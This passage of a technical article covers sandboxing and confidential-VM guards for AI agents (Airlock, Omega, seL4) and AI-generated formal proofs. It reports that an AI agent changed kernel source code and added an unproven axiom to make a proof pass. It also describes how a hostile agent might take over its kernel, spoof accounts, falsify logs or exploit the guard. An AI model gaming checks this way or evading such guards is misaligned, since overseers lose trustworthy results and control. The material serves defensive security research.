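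Most of the guard's policy software comes from OpenShell, an Nvidia program that runs agents under rules set by the user. OpenShell can run the agent and its supervisor in separate containers, but the containers share one kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues moved the supervisor into the guard VM and left only untrusted helper programs beside the agent.

### How the guard handles a request

Before the agent starts, the user lists the network addresses it may reach and the files it may read or write, and gives the guard any access keys the agent will need. Suppose the agent then wants to book a flight:

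1. A helper program in the agent's VM intercepts the connection and passes it to the guard.
2. The guard's supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's rules.
3. If the rules allow it, the supervisor opens the connection through the guard's own network card.
4. The agent's request contains a fake access key. The supervisor replaces it with the real one, sends the request to the airline and passes back the reply.

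An agent that takes over its own kernel can bypass the helper program, but its VM has no other route to the network. The agent does not hold the real key, though it can still use the key for anything the rules permit, and it could learn the key if a website repeated it in a reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with credentials that are tied to one connection or that never leave the guard.

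The guard also controls the disk that holds the agent VM's whole file system, and it checks each file request against rules for the file's path and the user account making the request. But the guard relies on the agent's kernel to identify the account. An agent that controlled its kernel could probably make its requests appear to come from the administrator account, so only the restrictions on that account would still hold. An operator should therefore keep any file the agent must never read out of the directory that the guard shares.

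The guard also logs file accesses and network connections and copies the log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. An agent that took over the guard could falsify later entries but not those already copied. New HTTPS connections wait until the ledger has recorded them, which adds about 3.8 seconds to an average task.

### Memory and signals that bypass the host

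In place of the usual bounce buffers, which the host can read, Airlock needs memory that only the two VMs can use. It gets this from MICA, an extension of Arm's Realm Management Monitor (RMM) that Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sharing is caring*. The set-up works like this:

1. The host creates both VMs and sets aside memory for the shared region. The RMM adds the region to each VM's page table but blocks access for now.
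2. Each VM gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other VM by its launch measurement, describes the region and marks the agent's VM as restricted.
3. The RMM checks that the policies agree and that the measurements match its own records.
4. The RMM opens the region to both VMs. It also removes all memory that the agent's VM shares with the host and refuses to add any more.
5. The RMM fixes both policies and includes them in its attestation reports.

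If memory(x) is the set of physical pages that x can access, the result is:

memory(agent's VM) ∩ memory(host) = ∅

memory(agent's VM) ∩ memory(guard VM) = shared region

This should also close a gap in standard Arm CCA, where a faulty hypervisor could offer a confidential VM a page of the host's kernel as a shared buffer. After step 4, the RMM would refuse to map that page into the agent's VM. The agent can't enter the VM before then, because its files arrive through the shared region.

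The VMs also need to signal each other when new data is waiting. The host normally delivers such signals as virtual interrupts, which it places in a small set of registers. Airlock's RMM reserves one of these registers and reports one fewer to the host. When one VM signals the other, the RMM checks that both policies allow it and puts the interrupt in the reserved register. If the receiving VM is running on another core, the RMM interrupts that core. Otherwise, it delivers the signal when the host next runs the VM. The RMM clears the register before the host regains control.

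The host can still detect that a signal is on its way because it can read part of the state of the prototype's interrupt controller. Hiding this requires GICv5, Arm's newer interrupt controller.

### Airlock's speed

No processor with Arm CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock, so they used a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small Arm board. The board lacks CCA's hardware checks, and a research system called OpenCCA imitates the confidential part of the machine in software. The results therefore estimate how Airlock would perform on real CCA hardware.

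| Test | Compared with | Result for Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two VMs | Signals sent through the host | 9.9 microseconds instead of 38.5 |
| 64-byte message and reply | Both programs in one confidential VM | 30.9 microseconds instead of 35.3 |
| 256 KB message and reply | Both programs in one confidential VM | 374.5 microseconds instead of 171.8 |
| Socket throughput | Both programs in one confidential VM | 51–70% lower |
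| File reads from the cache | Agent's VM with its own disk | Within 1% |
| File reads and writes that bypass the cache | Agent's VM with its own disk | 3–13% lower throughput |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | Agent's VM with its own disk | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Complete agent task | Agent and supervisor in one confidential VM | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7 |

Despite the loss of socket throughput, the link between the VMs shouldn't by itself limit downloads, because even the slowest result, 4.1 Gbit/s, exceeds the 2.5 Gbit/s of the board's network card. Programs that force every write to disk, as many databases do, would be affected more.

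For the last row, the team ran 12 tasks six times each with OpenClaw, an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet. Work on the board took 33% longer, but total time rose only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Some of the slowdown may come from how the board's resources were divided, since the agent's VM had two processor cores and the single VM in the comparison had three.

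That comparison already included a confidential VM, so the 7% leaves out the overhead of the confidential VM itself. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier design from the same group, gives some idea of that overhead. It put an agent and a small language model in separate confidential VMs on a similar board. Queries took 1–3% longer than in ordinary VMs and 4–5% longer than in ordinary processes. But each query took between 98 and 485 seconds because the model ran on the board's slow processor, so most communication delays would barely affect these percentages.

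These tests measure speed. Nobody told a capable model to break out of Airlock, as Trail of Bits did with QEMU.

### What has to work correctly

Airlock takes QEMU's usual network and disk emulation out of the agent's reach. In exchange, its guarantees depend on:

- **Arm's hardware and firmware**, including the modified RMM.
- **The whole guard VM**, with its Linux kernel, OpenShell's supervisor, the policy checks, the device software and the logging service.
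- **The user's rules**, which must forbid what the user wants forbidden.
- **The attestation check**, which must compare the right measurements and reject old reports.

MICA adds 3,723 lines to the RMM, and Airlock's signalling adds another 629. Al Sadi and colleagues describe MICA's addition as 7%, which implies an RMM of about 53,000 lines, but *AgenTEE* gives about 27,000. The sources may count different versions or parts. Both figures are well above seL4's roughly 10,000 lines.

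The guard's Linux kernel is a bigger worry. Airlock adds about 8,800 lines of code to the guard VM, mostly in Rust, but Linux has millions. By default, the guard's kernel processes socket messages from the agent's VM because this is faster than using a user-mode program. A flaw in that code could give the agent control of the guard's kernel, and so of the real access keys. Airlock also has a slower user-mode version, which is probably the better choice for isolating an agent that can find new kernel flaws.

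Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of permitted services. They also don't claim to block every covert channel, such as the one through the device registers that the host still emulates.

Arm CCA doesn't prevent data on the disk from being replaced with an older copy. The team tested ShieldFS, a file system that detects this, but it slowed large reads from 112 to 14 MB/s even without Airlock's file sharing. They attribute the slowdown to the board, which has no hardware support for encryption.

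### A guard that runs on seL4

Replacing the guard's Linux with seL4 would address Airlock's largest unverified part. The benefits are an inference from how the two systems work.

The main gain would be that the guard could be divided, with separate protection domains for the file server, the socket software, the policy checks, the network driver and the store of access keys. An agent that exploited a flaw in the file server would get the files that the server handles, but not the keys. In the present design, the same flaw would give the agent a foothold in a Linux system that also holds the keys, where only Linux protects them. The agent's messages would also no longer reach any complex code in the guard's kernel.

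This would take a lot of work:

- seL4 would need a version that runs at the privilege level of a CCA guest kernel and can use the RMM's services, with proofs to match.
- Someone would have to move OpenShell's supervisor, the device software and an encryption library to seL4, or write smaller replacements. LionsOS already has some suitable network components.
- The set-up would have to give each protection domain the right capabilities, and the proofs for this step are incomplete on 64-bit Arm.

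The policy checks would remain unverified, so the guard might still approve a request it should refuse. A flaw in the RMM would also still expose both VMs. The plan is attractive because the agent could stay on Linux, and only the guard, which has a few fixed tasks, would have to change.

### Many agents in one confidential VM

Airlock needs two confidential VMs for each agent, which becomes expensive when a cloud company runs thousands of agents. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe Omega, which instead puts many agents in one confidential VM on an AMD processor and connects that VM to an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. They report that an AMD server supports only about 500 confidential VMs and that each takes about 18 seconds to start.

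#### Threat model and isolation

Omega mainly defends against the cloud operator, who may control the hypervisor, storage and network. It also treats agents, models and tools as untrusted until it has measured them, then assumes they behave as measured and doesn't defend against a later takeover. This assumption is weak for an agent, whose behaviour can change with every email it reads. Omega partly compensates by checking each tool call and each message between agents against a policy, outside the agent's program.

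Omega isolates agents inside the VM with SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which AMD's ownership table enforces. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform that manages the agents at the next, and the agents and the model software at the lowest. The levels protect the platform from the agents, but there are too few to give each agent its own, so the platform keeps the agents apart with page tables it controls. The prototype's platform uses Linux, so an agent that exploited a flaw in Linux could reach all the others.

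| | Airlock | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the agent | Hostile, with control of its own kernel | Untrusted until measured |
| Separation of agent and guard | Two confidential VMs | Privilege levels in one confidential VM |
| Separation of agents | One confidential VM each | Page tables managed by a shared platform |
| Where the model runs | Any service the rules allow | On a confidential GPU within the same system |
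| What attestation covers | The guard's software, the identity of the agent's VM and the memory they share | Platform, GPU, model, agent, policies, each request and its result |

#### Attestation of each answer

For each answer, Omega can give the user a signed report that lists the model, the agent's code, the policies, the request and the result. It saves time by measuring the unchanging parts only once and reusing the results. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, the agent 1.6, and the input and output about 0.2. Attestation therefore takes about 25.7 seconds for the first answer and as little as 0.2 seconds for later ones.

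Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool that checks security protocols, to prove that if a user accepts a report, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that AMD's own reports are accurate. The four attacks that ETH Zurich researchers published in 2026 broke this assumption on processors without AMD's fixes.

#### Measured overhead

On a benchmark of website tasks, Omega took 5–20% less time per step than a separate confidential VM for each agent. It took 7% more than ordinary VMs and 36% more than containers, both with the GPU's protection off. Omega started an agent about 181 times faster than a confidential VM could be started, and used about a tenth of the memory.

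These figures are too favorable to Omega, because the prototype lacked the privilege levels and measured boot that the design depends on. The team timed the switch between levels separately and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time. That estimate is plausible for the switches alone, but nobody has measured the complete system.

Omega's policies also blocked every attack in tests where 90–100% had succeeded without them. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and matched a policy to each type. For one type, they relied on the user to refuse permission. An operator who doesn't know the attack in advance should expect worse results.

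### The cost of protection on servers

A confidential VM adds very little overhead to work that stays within the processor and its memory. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured a slowdown of 0.77% on SEV-SNP for a program that multiplied matrices and seldom called the operating system. Agents call it much more often, to open files and connections. The same paper attributes most of the added overhead in such cases to emulated devices and to copying data through bounce buffers.

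Running the model on a confidential GPU adds its own overhead. In Omega's tests, throughput fell by less than 3% at one request a second, but the wait for the first word of an answer rose from 22.7 milliseconds in an ordinary VM to 31.3. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a clear delay for users and a steady loss of throughput with two other models. It recommends that operators measure the overhead for each model they plan to run instead of assuming a fixed figure.

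### Other systems for confidential agents

In a May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues examined Omega and six other systems in depth. Two of the survey's three authors also worked on Airlock and on CAEC, one of the systems below.

| System | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | Keeps the most sensitive layers of a model in a TEE | Tool calls, memory and messages between agents |
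| CMIF | Processes the first layer on the user's device and disguises sensitive words before the GPU handles the rest | Tool calls and the origin of data |
| TEECHAT | Runs a chatbot in a confidential VM | Tool calls and messages between agents |
| AttestMCP | Adds attestation to MCP, a common protocol between agents and tools | Whether a genuine tool's answers are safe |
| CAEC | Lets confidential VMs on Arm share memory without the host | Where data came from, and other processors |
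| BlockA2A | Records what agents do on a blockchain | Whether the agents ran correctly |

TEESlice, CMIF and TEECHAT protect a single exchange with a model, so they do little for an agent that uses tools over many steps. The survey found no confidential system that protects the searchable databases in which many agents keep their long-term memory. Omega comes close because it encrypts a log of each agent's saved state and uses a counter to detect old copies.

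MICA, which the survey doesn't list among its main systems, goes furthest in controlling how agents and other components communicate. A VM's policy can restrict its partner's connections as well as its own, and the RMM traces these connections from VM to VM before opening any of them. This resembles Alhindi's check of which agents can pass text to which, but in MICA the firmware enforces the result between complete Linux VMs. In one test, Al Sadi and colleagues placed a safety filter between an agent and its model, so that neither could reach the other except through the filter. They ran this test in an emulator to show that the design works, not to measure its speed.

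MICA and Airlock build on CAEC's shared memory, which makes them hard to port to AMD processors. SEV-SNP encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a separate key, so two VMs can't read the same private page, and Forough and colleagues conclude that AMD would have to change its hardware to allow this. Intel could add this sharing to the TDX module. For AMD, Abdollahi and colleagues suggest putting the guard at a higher privilege level inside the agent's own VM, much as VeriSMo does with its security module.

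## The cost of building, proving and running such systems

Almost every change that would make seL4 better suited to agents, such as IOMMU support or running on many cores, needs new proofs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues estimated in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (2017) that verifying seL4 cost about five times as much as engineering embedded software well by ordinary methods, though less than traditional certification at the highest level. AI models have since made proofs much cheaper, but someone still has to write the drivers and services that seL4 leaves out.

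### Why proofs grow faster than code

The rule that effort grows with the square of a specification's size comes from measurements of existing proofs. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, compared the size of each lemma's statement with the length of its proof. A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a larger one. They found a quadratic relationship across 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and a public archive, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. Other measurements showed that seL4's specification grows in proportion to its code, and that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these suggest:

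effort = c × n²

Here n is the size of the specification and c is a constant that varies widely between projects. The fit is also much weaker if n includes definitions that the proof never uses. In a later study of the whole archive, only about 50 of 200 entries fitted the rule well, though software proofs fitted it best. The rule is useful for rough comparisons but not for quoting a price.

A plausible reason for the square is that every operation in a kernel has to preserve every rule about the kernel's data. A new feature usually adds both operations and rules. If it enlarges the specification by a fraction f and interacts with everything already there, the extra effort is:

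c(n + fn)² − cn² = cn² × (2f + f²)

If the feature is completely separate, the extra effort is only cn² × f², where cn² is the original effort and f is the fraction the feature adds. A feature that adds 15% then takes 2% of the original effort instead of 32%. For seL4's first proof, which took 11 person-years, that is about three person-months instead of three and a half person-years.

MCS, the version of seL4 with strict processor budgets, is close to the kind of change that takes a lot of work to verify. McInerney (2024) says in *seL4 verification* that MCS adds about 15% to the code, but also adds new kinds of kernel object and affects existing rules. For example, one loop merges pieces of a program's time budget until the result is at least twice the kernel's longest possible running time. To prove that the loop ends, the team had to show that every budget is at least that large, which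 became a new rule for the whole kernel.

Verifying IOMMU support would probably take a lot of work for the same reason. A page of memory could appear in a program's page table and a device's page table at once, so the proofs about deleting and reusing memory would have to cover both. The proofs would also have to allow for devices that change memory while the kernel is running.

The boot code should be easier to separate because it runs once, before any user program, but it has to handle differences between machines. On Arm, developers set the memory layout when they compile seL4, whereas Arm servers report it only at startup. In a talk listed by the seL4 Foundation, Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality proposes moving machine-specific decisions into a separate program that runs first and gives the kernel a list of resources. This would give the proof a clearer starting point, but the separate program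 would still have to be correct.

If verification effort grows with the square of specification size n, splitting a specification into k equal, independent modules could in theory divide the effort by k, since k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, and seL4's functions are too interdependent to benefit much. Splitting works better outside the kernel. LionsOS consists mostly of components with fewer than 500 lines each, and because seL4 isolates them, developers can verify each one separately. New features for agents should therefore go into user-mode components wherever possible.

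### More platforms and more cores

Moving seL4's proofs to a new board used to take manual work even if the kernel barely changed. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, traces the problem to the C preprocessor, which replaces names with their definitions before the proof assistant processes the code. If the highest interrupt number on one board is 187, for example, the proof has to refer to 187 instead of a name, so it fails on a board where the number is different.

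Klein's team put such numbers inside small functions, so that proofs can refer to the functions by name. For features that developers switch on or off, they replaced preprocessor commands with ordinary if-statements. One proof can then cover both settings, and the compiler still produces the same machine code as before. In a year, the number of Arm platforms with verification support rose from three to all 23. On RISC-V, only one of the five platforms Klein lists had proofs. He hopes to cover all combinations of options eventually, which he counts as 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

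A kernel that runs on several cores is harder to prove correct, because its steps on one core can fall between its steps on another. The current multicore version of seL4 prevents this with a lock, which Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reports makes critical operations take around 50% longer. seL4's operations are so short that waiting for the lock takes up a large share of their time. The multikernel doesn't need this lock. Its proof, funded by a German government agency, was in progress in September 2025 and remained so in March 2026.

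The multikernel would suit a server with many small agents, each on its own core. An agent that compiles large programs needs several cores for one VM, which is probably harder to provide when each core has its own kernel and memory. Riverside Research has built a different prototype, in which one core runs the kernel for all the others. That keeps concurrency out of the kernel, but every system call must go through that core, and there is only a preliminary idea for the proof.

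### What AI models can prove

Writing proofs suits language models unusually well because a proof assistant rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof. Experiments since late 2025 range from single theorems about seL4 to a complete kernel.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small model suggests one proof step at a time, Isabelle tries each step, and other tools discard dead ends. The system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems tested, while Isabelle's best automatic tool alone proved 40.3%. The theorems it proved were mostly easy, though, and accounted for only 36% of the lines in the human proofs. It proved about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs had more than 10 lines.

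Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model of similar size to write each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle. It proved about half of 660 important seL4 theorems. Both teams used models small enough for a company to run itself, so their results are weak evidence of the limits of the strongest models.

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on code from eight verified systems written in Rust, including a page table and an operating system kernel. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the 849 tasks. Running it on all of them cost about $11,600, which is little compared with the cost of the person-years that such proofs used to take. In the normal tasks, the model could use helper lemmas that human experts had stated. Without them, it had to break the problem down itself, and the cost per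 task nearly quadrupled.

In the most ambitious experiment, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify the whole of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The project, described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework.

| Study | Task | Success | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | About 2,800 seL4 theorems | 77.6% | 139 minutes per proof on average, but most took under 10 |
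| Zhang and colleagues | 660 important seL4 theorems | 51.7% | One attempt at the whole proof, on a model that can run locally |
| Yang and colleagues | 849 tasks from Rust systems | 94% | $14 and 15 minutes per task |
| Yang and colleagues | 460 of these tasks, without helper lemmas | 87% | $52 and 31 minutes per task |
| Yang and colleagues | Hardest project, without helper lemmas | 41% | $96 per task |
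| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines | Complete | 102 days |

Yang and colleagues doubt that most developers would pay tens or hundreds of dollars to verify a function every time they edit it. This objection is fair for ordinary software but much weaker for a kernel that changes slowly and protects all the software running on it. Opus 4.5 is also a year old, and current models are considerably stronger.

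The xv6 proof covers much of what seL4's proofs assume. It applies to the compiled program and includes the boot code, the TLB, eight processor cores and DMA from a disk controller. It also shows that an arbitrary program in xv6's sandbox cannot corrupt the kernel or change files, except through files that were already open when the sandbox started. But it doesn't show that one program's secrets can't leak to another. seL4's confidentiality proof does, except for leaks through timing. The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, roughly ten times the ratio in seL4's first proof. Length matters less when a machine writes the proof and another program checks it, though slow checking did delay the researchers' work.

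The agents still needed experts. They were good at filling in proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency. Several times they added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard the work and state the goal more precisely. The researchers' instructions were about three times as long as their paper.

### Wrong specifications and wrong hardware models

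One agent couldn't prove that a file-system function in xv6 was correct because the kernel had a bug. On one attempt it changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and on another it added an axiom to fill the gap in the proof. The researchers caught the axiom because their tools automatically listed every assumption behind the final theorem. Anyone who lets agents write proofs needs a similar check and a way to keep them from changing the code or the theorem unnoticed.

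*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker can't detect when a theorem states the wrong property. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters, and a key-derivation function passed every proof despite having two values swapped. The paper still estimates that agents reduced the cost of this level of assurance by a factor of 20 to 40.

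If proof effort for seL4 fell even twentyfold, a proof that once took three and a half person-years would take about two person-months. Writing the specification would then be a much larger share of the work. For an IOMMU, someone would have to specify exactly which memory each device may access, including while the kernel is taking a page away. Generating specifications automatically can leave gaps. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a tool that derives them from existing tests, so each specification covers only the sequence of calls in its test, while an agent attacking the system could use any other sequence.

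The model of the hardware can be wrong too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short test programs on an emulator, a simulated processor and a real RISC-V board, then proved that their model allowed each result. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V model during the project. Such tests can expose a wrong model, but they can't show that a chip will never do something the model rules out. Testing many chips would reduce this risk, and AI could help write the tests. To reduce it much further, manufacturers would have to publish more about their designs.

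### How fast seL4 runs

Heiser says that seL4 sets the benchmark for microkernel performance, but the comparison he cites dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how seL4 compares with other kernels today. He acknowledges that running a Linux driver in a VM on seL4 reduces performance, but gives no figure. An operator would need to measure the reduction on their own hardware. If the alternative is a VM on KVM, they would need to measure that too, since both need a second stage of address translation.

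For most agents, the speed of message passing hardly matters. If each tool call took an extra 10 microseconds, an agent that made 1,000 calls would lose a hundredth of a second. Even Airlock's much larger delays lengthened tasks by only 7%. The speed of work inside the VM matters more, especially for agents that compile programs or search many files.

Memory management can add overhead that is easy to overlook. Zhu found that a poorly designed memory manager on seL4 makes each allocation slow. The solution is to do most of the capability work in advance, so that memory is ready when a program asks for it.

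### Writing software for seL4

Ordinary agent tools such as compilers, Git and command-line programs can't run directly on seL4. They expect POSIX, a standard set of functions for opening files, starting programs and using other services of a Unix-like system, and seL4 provides none of these itself. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" and says most successful deployments relied on its creators or on companies that hired several UNSW graduates.

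Several frameworks now supply the missing parts:

| Framework | Intended use | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| LionsOS | Embedded systems with fixed components | Open source; runs the seL4 Foundation's website |
| Kry10 OS | Embedded systems and machines | Commercial product |
| Sculpt OS | General-purpose computers | Open source |
| Atoll | Secure private network services | In-house system at Neutrality |
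| Carrels | Server programs that start and stop as needed | Research project built on LionsOS |

LionsOS can run Python programs, which is enough for a simple agent that calls a model and a few fixed tools. A coding agent needs a Linux VM. LionsOS can now start Windows in a VM on x86. This would help agents that operate desktop software, but no seL4 proof covers VMs on x86.

AI could also ease the shortage of experts. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes HAMR, a set of tools with which AI agents design seL4 systems, write their code and help verify them. At set points in the workflow, people check whether the design and the properties to prove are right, which a proof checker can't decide for them.

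### Who uses seL4

seL4's best-known tests come from military research. DARPA put it on an autonomous Boeing helicopter, which flew successfully with it. Klein and colleagues report that professional testers were given full control of a Linux VM on one of the programme's vehicles and could not break out. The same testers had successfully attacked the original vehicles. This resembles an agent that has taken over its guest kernel, though, like the DEF CON drone challenge, the test predates today's AI models.

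NIO first put seL4 in the ONVO L60 and has since added it to other models. Heiser also reports that national security systems and air-to-ground communication equipment use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and built several products with it. Other groups are adapting it for satellites and small reconnaissance robots, and the industrial company ABB has evaluated it for control systems.

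Regulation may give more companies a reason to pay for proofs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from December 2027. June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, says the draft standard for operating systems now includes formal verification as a way to reduce security risks. Before she proposed this, the draft didn't mention verification, so makers of a verified kernel would have had to pay for weaker checks as well.

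### From cars to agent servers

The makers of a car or drone choose its software in advance and can plan every connection between components. LionsOS is built for such systems, with fixed rules for sharing memory and processor time based on the assumption that a system's needs won't suddenly change unless someone has attacked it. On a server for agents, sudden changes are normal. An agent may install a compiler, start ten helper agents and delete them an hour later.

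Giving each helper its own protection domain or VM requires a program that creates it and hands out capabilities while the system is running. That program needs authority over memory that any agent might use, so a mistake in it could connect two agents that should stay apart. The proofs about setting up a system at boot don't cover setup while it is running. Carrels tries to solve this problem with containers that a server can create, move and remove as needed. Its developers report low overhead in early tests, but have not proved that the software managing the containers is correct.

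Cloud servers also need protection from the host. A team at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has booted seL4 as the kernel of a confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP, and in September 2026 the team was adding remote attestation. This is an early step towards a small kernel for a guard like Airlock's, but seL4 does not yet have a verified configuration that fits this role.

For now, an operator could keep the seL4 system fixed and let agents change things only inside their Linux VMs. The operator might prepare eight VMs in advance, each with its own memory and a channel to a guard, and assign an empty one whenever an agent needs a separate helper. The guard's supervisor would have to erase each VM between jobs. A fixed pool limits the number of separate agents and leaves memory idle, but nobody has to create new capabilities while agents are running. Only Linux would still isolate agents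 that share a VM from each other.
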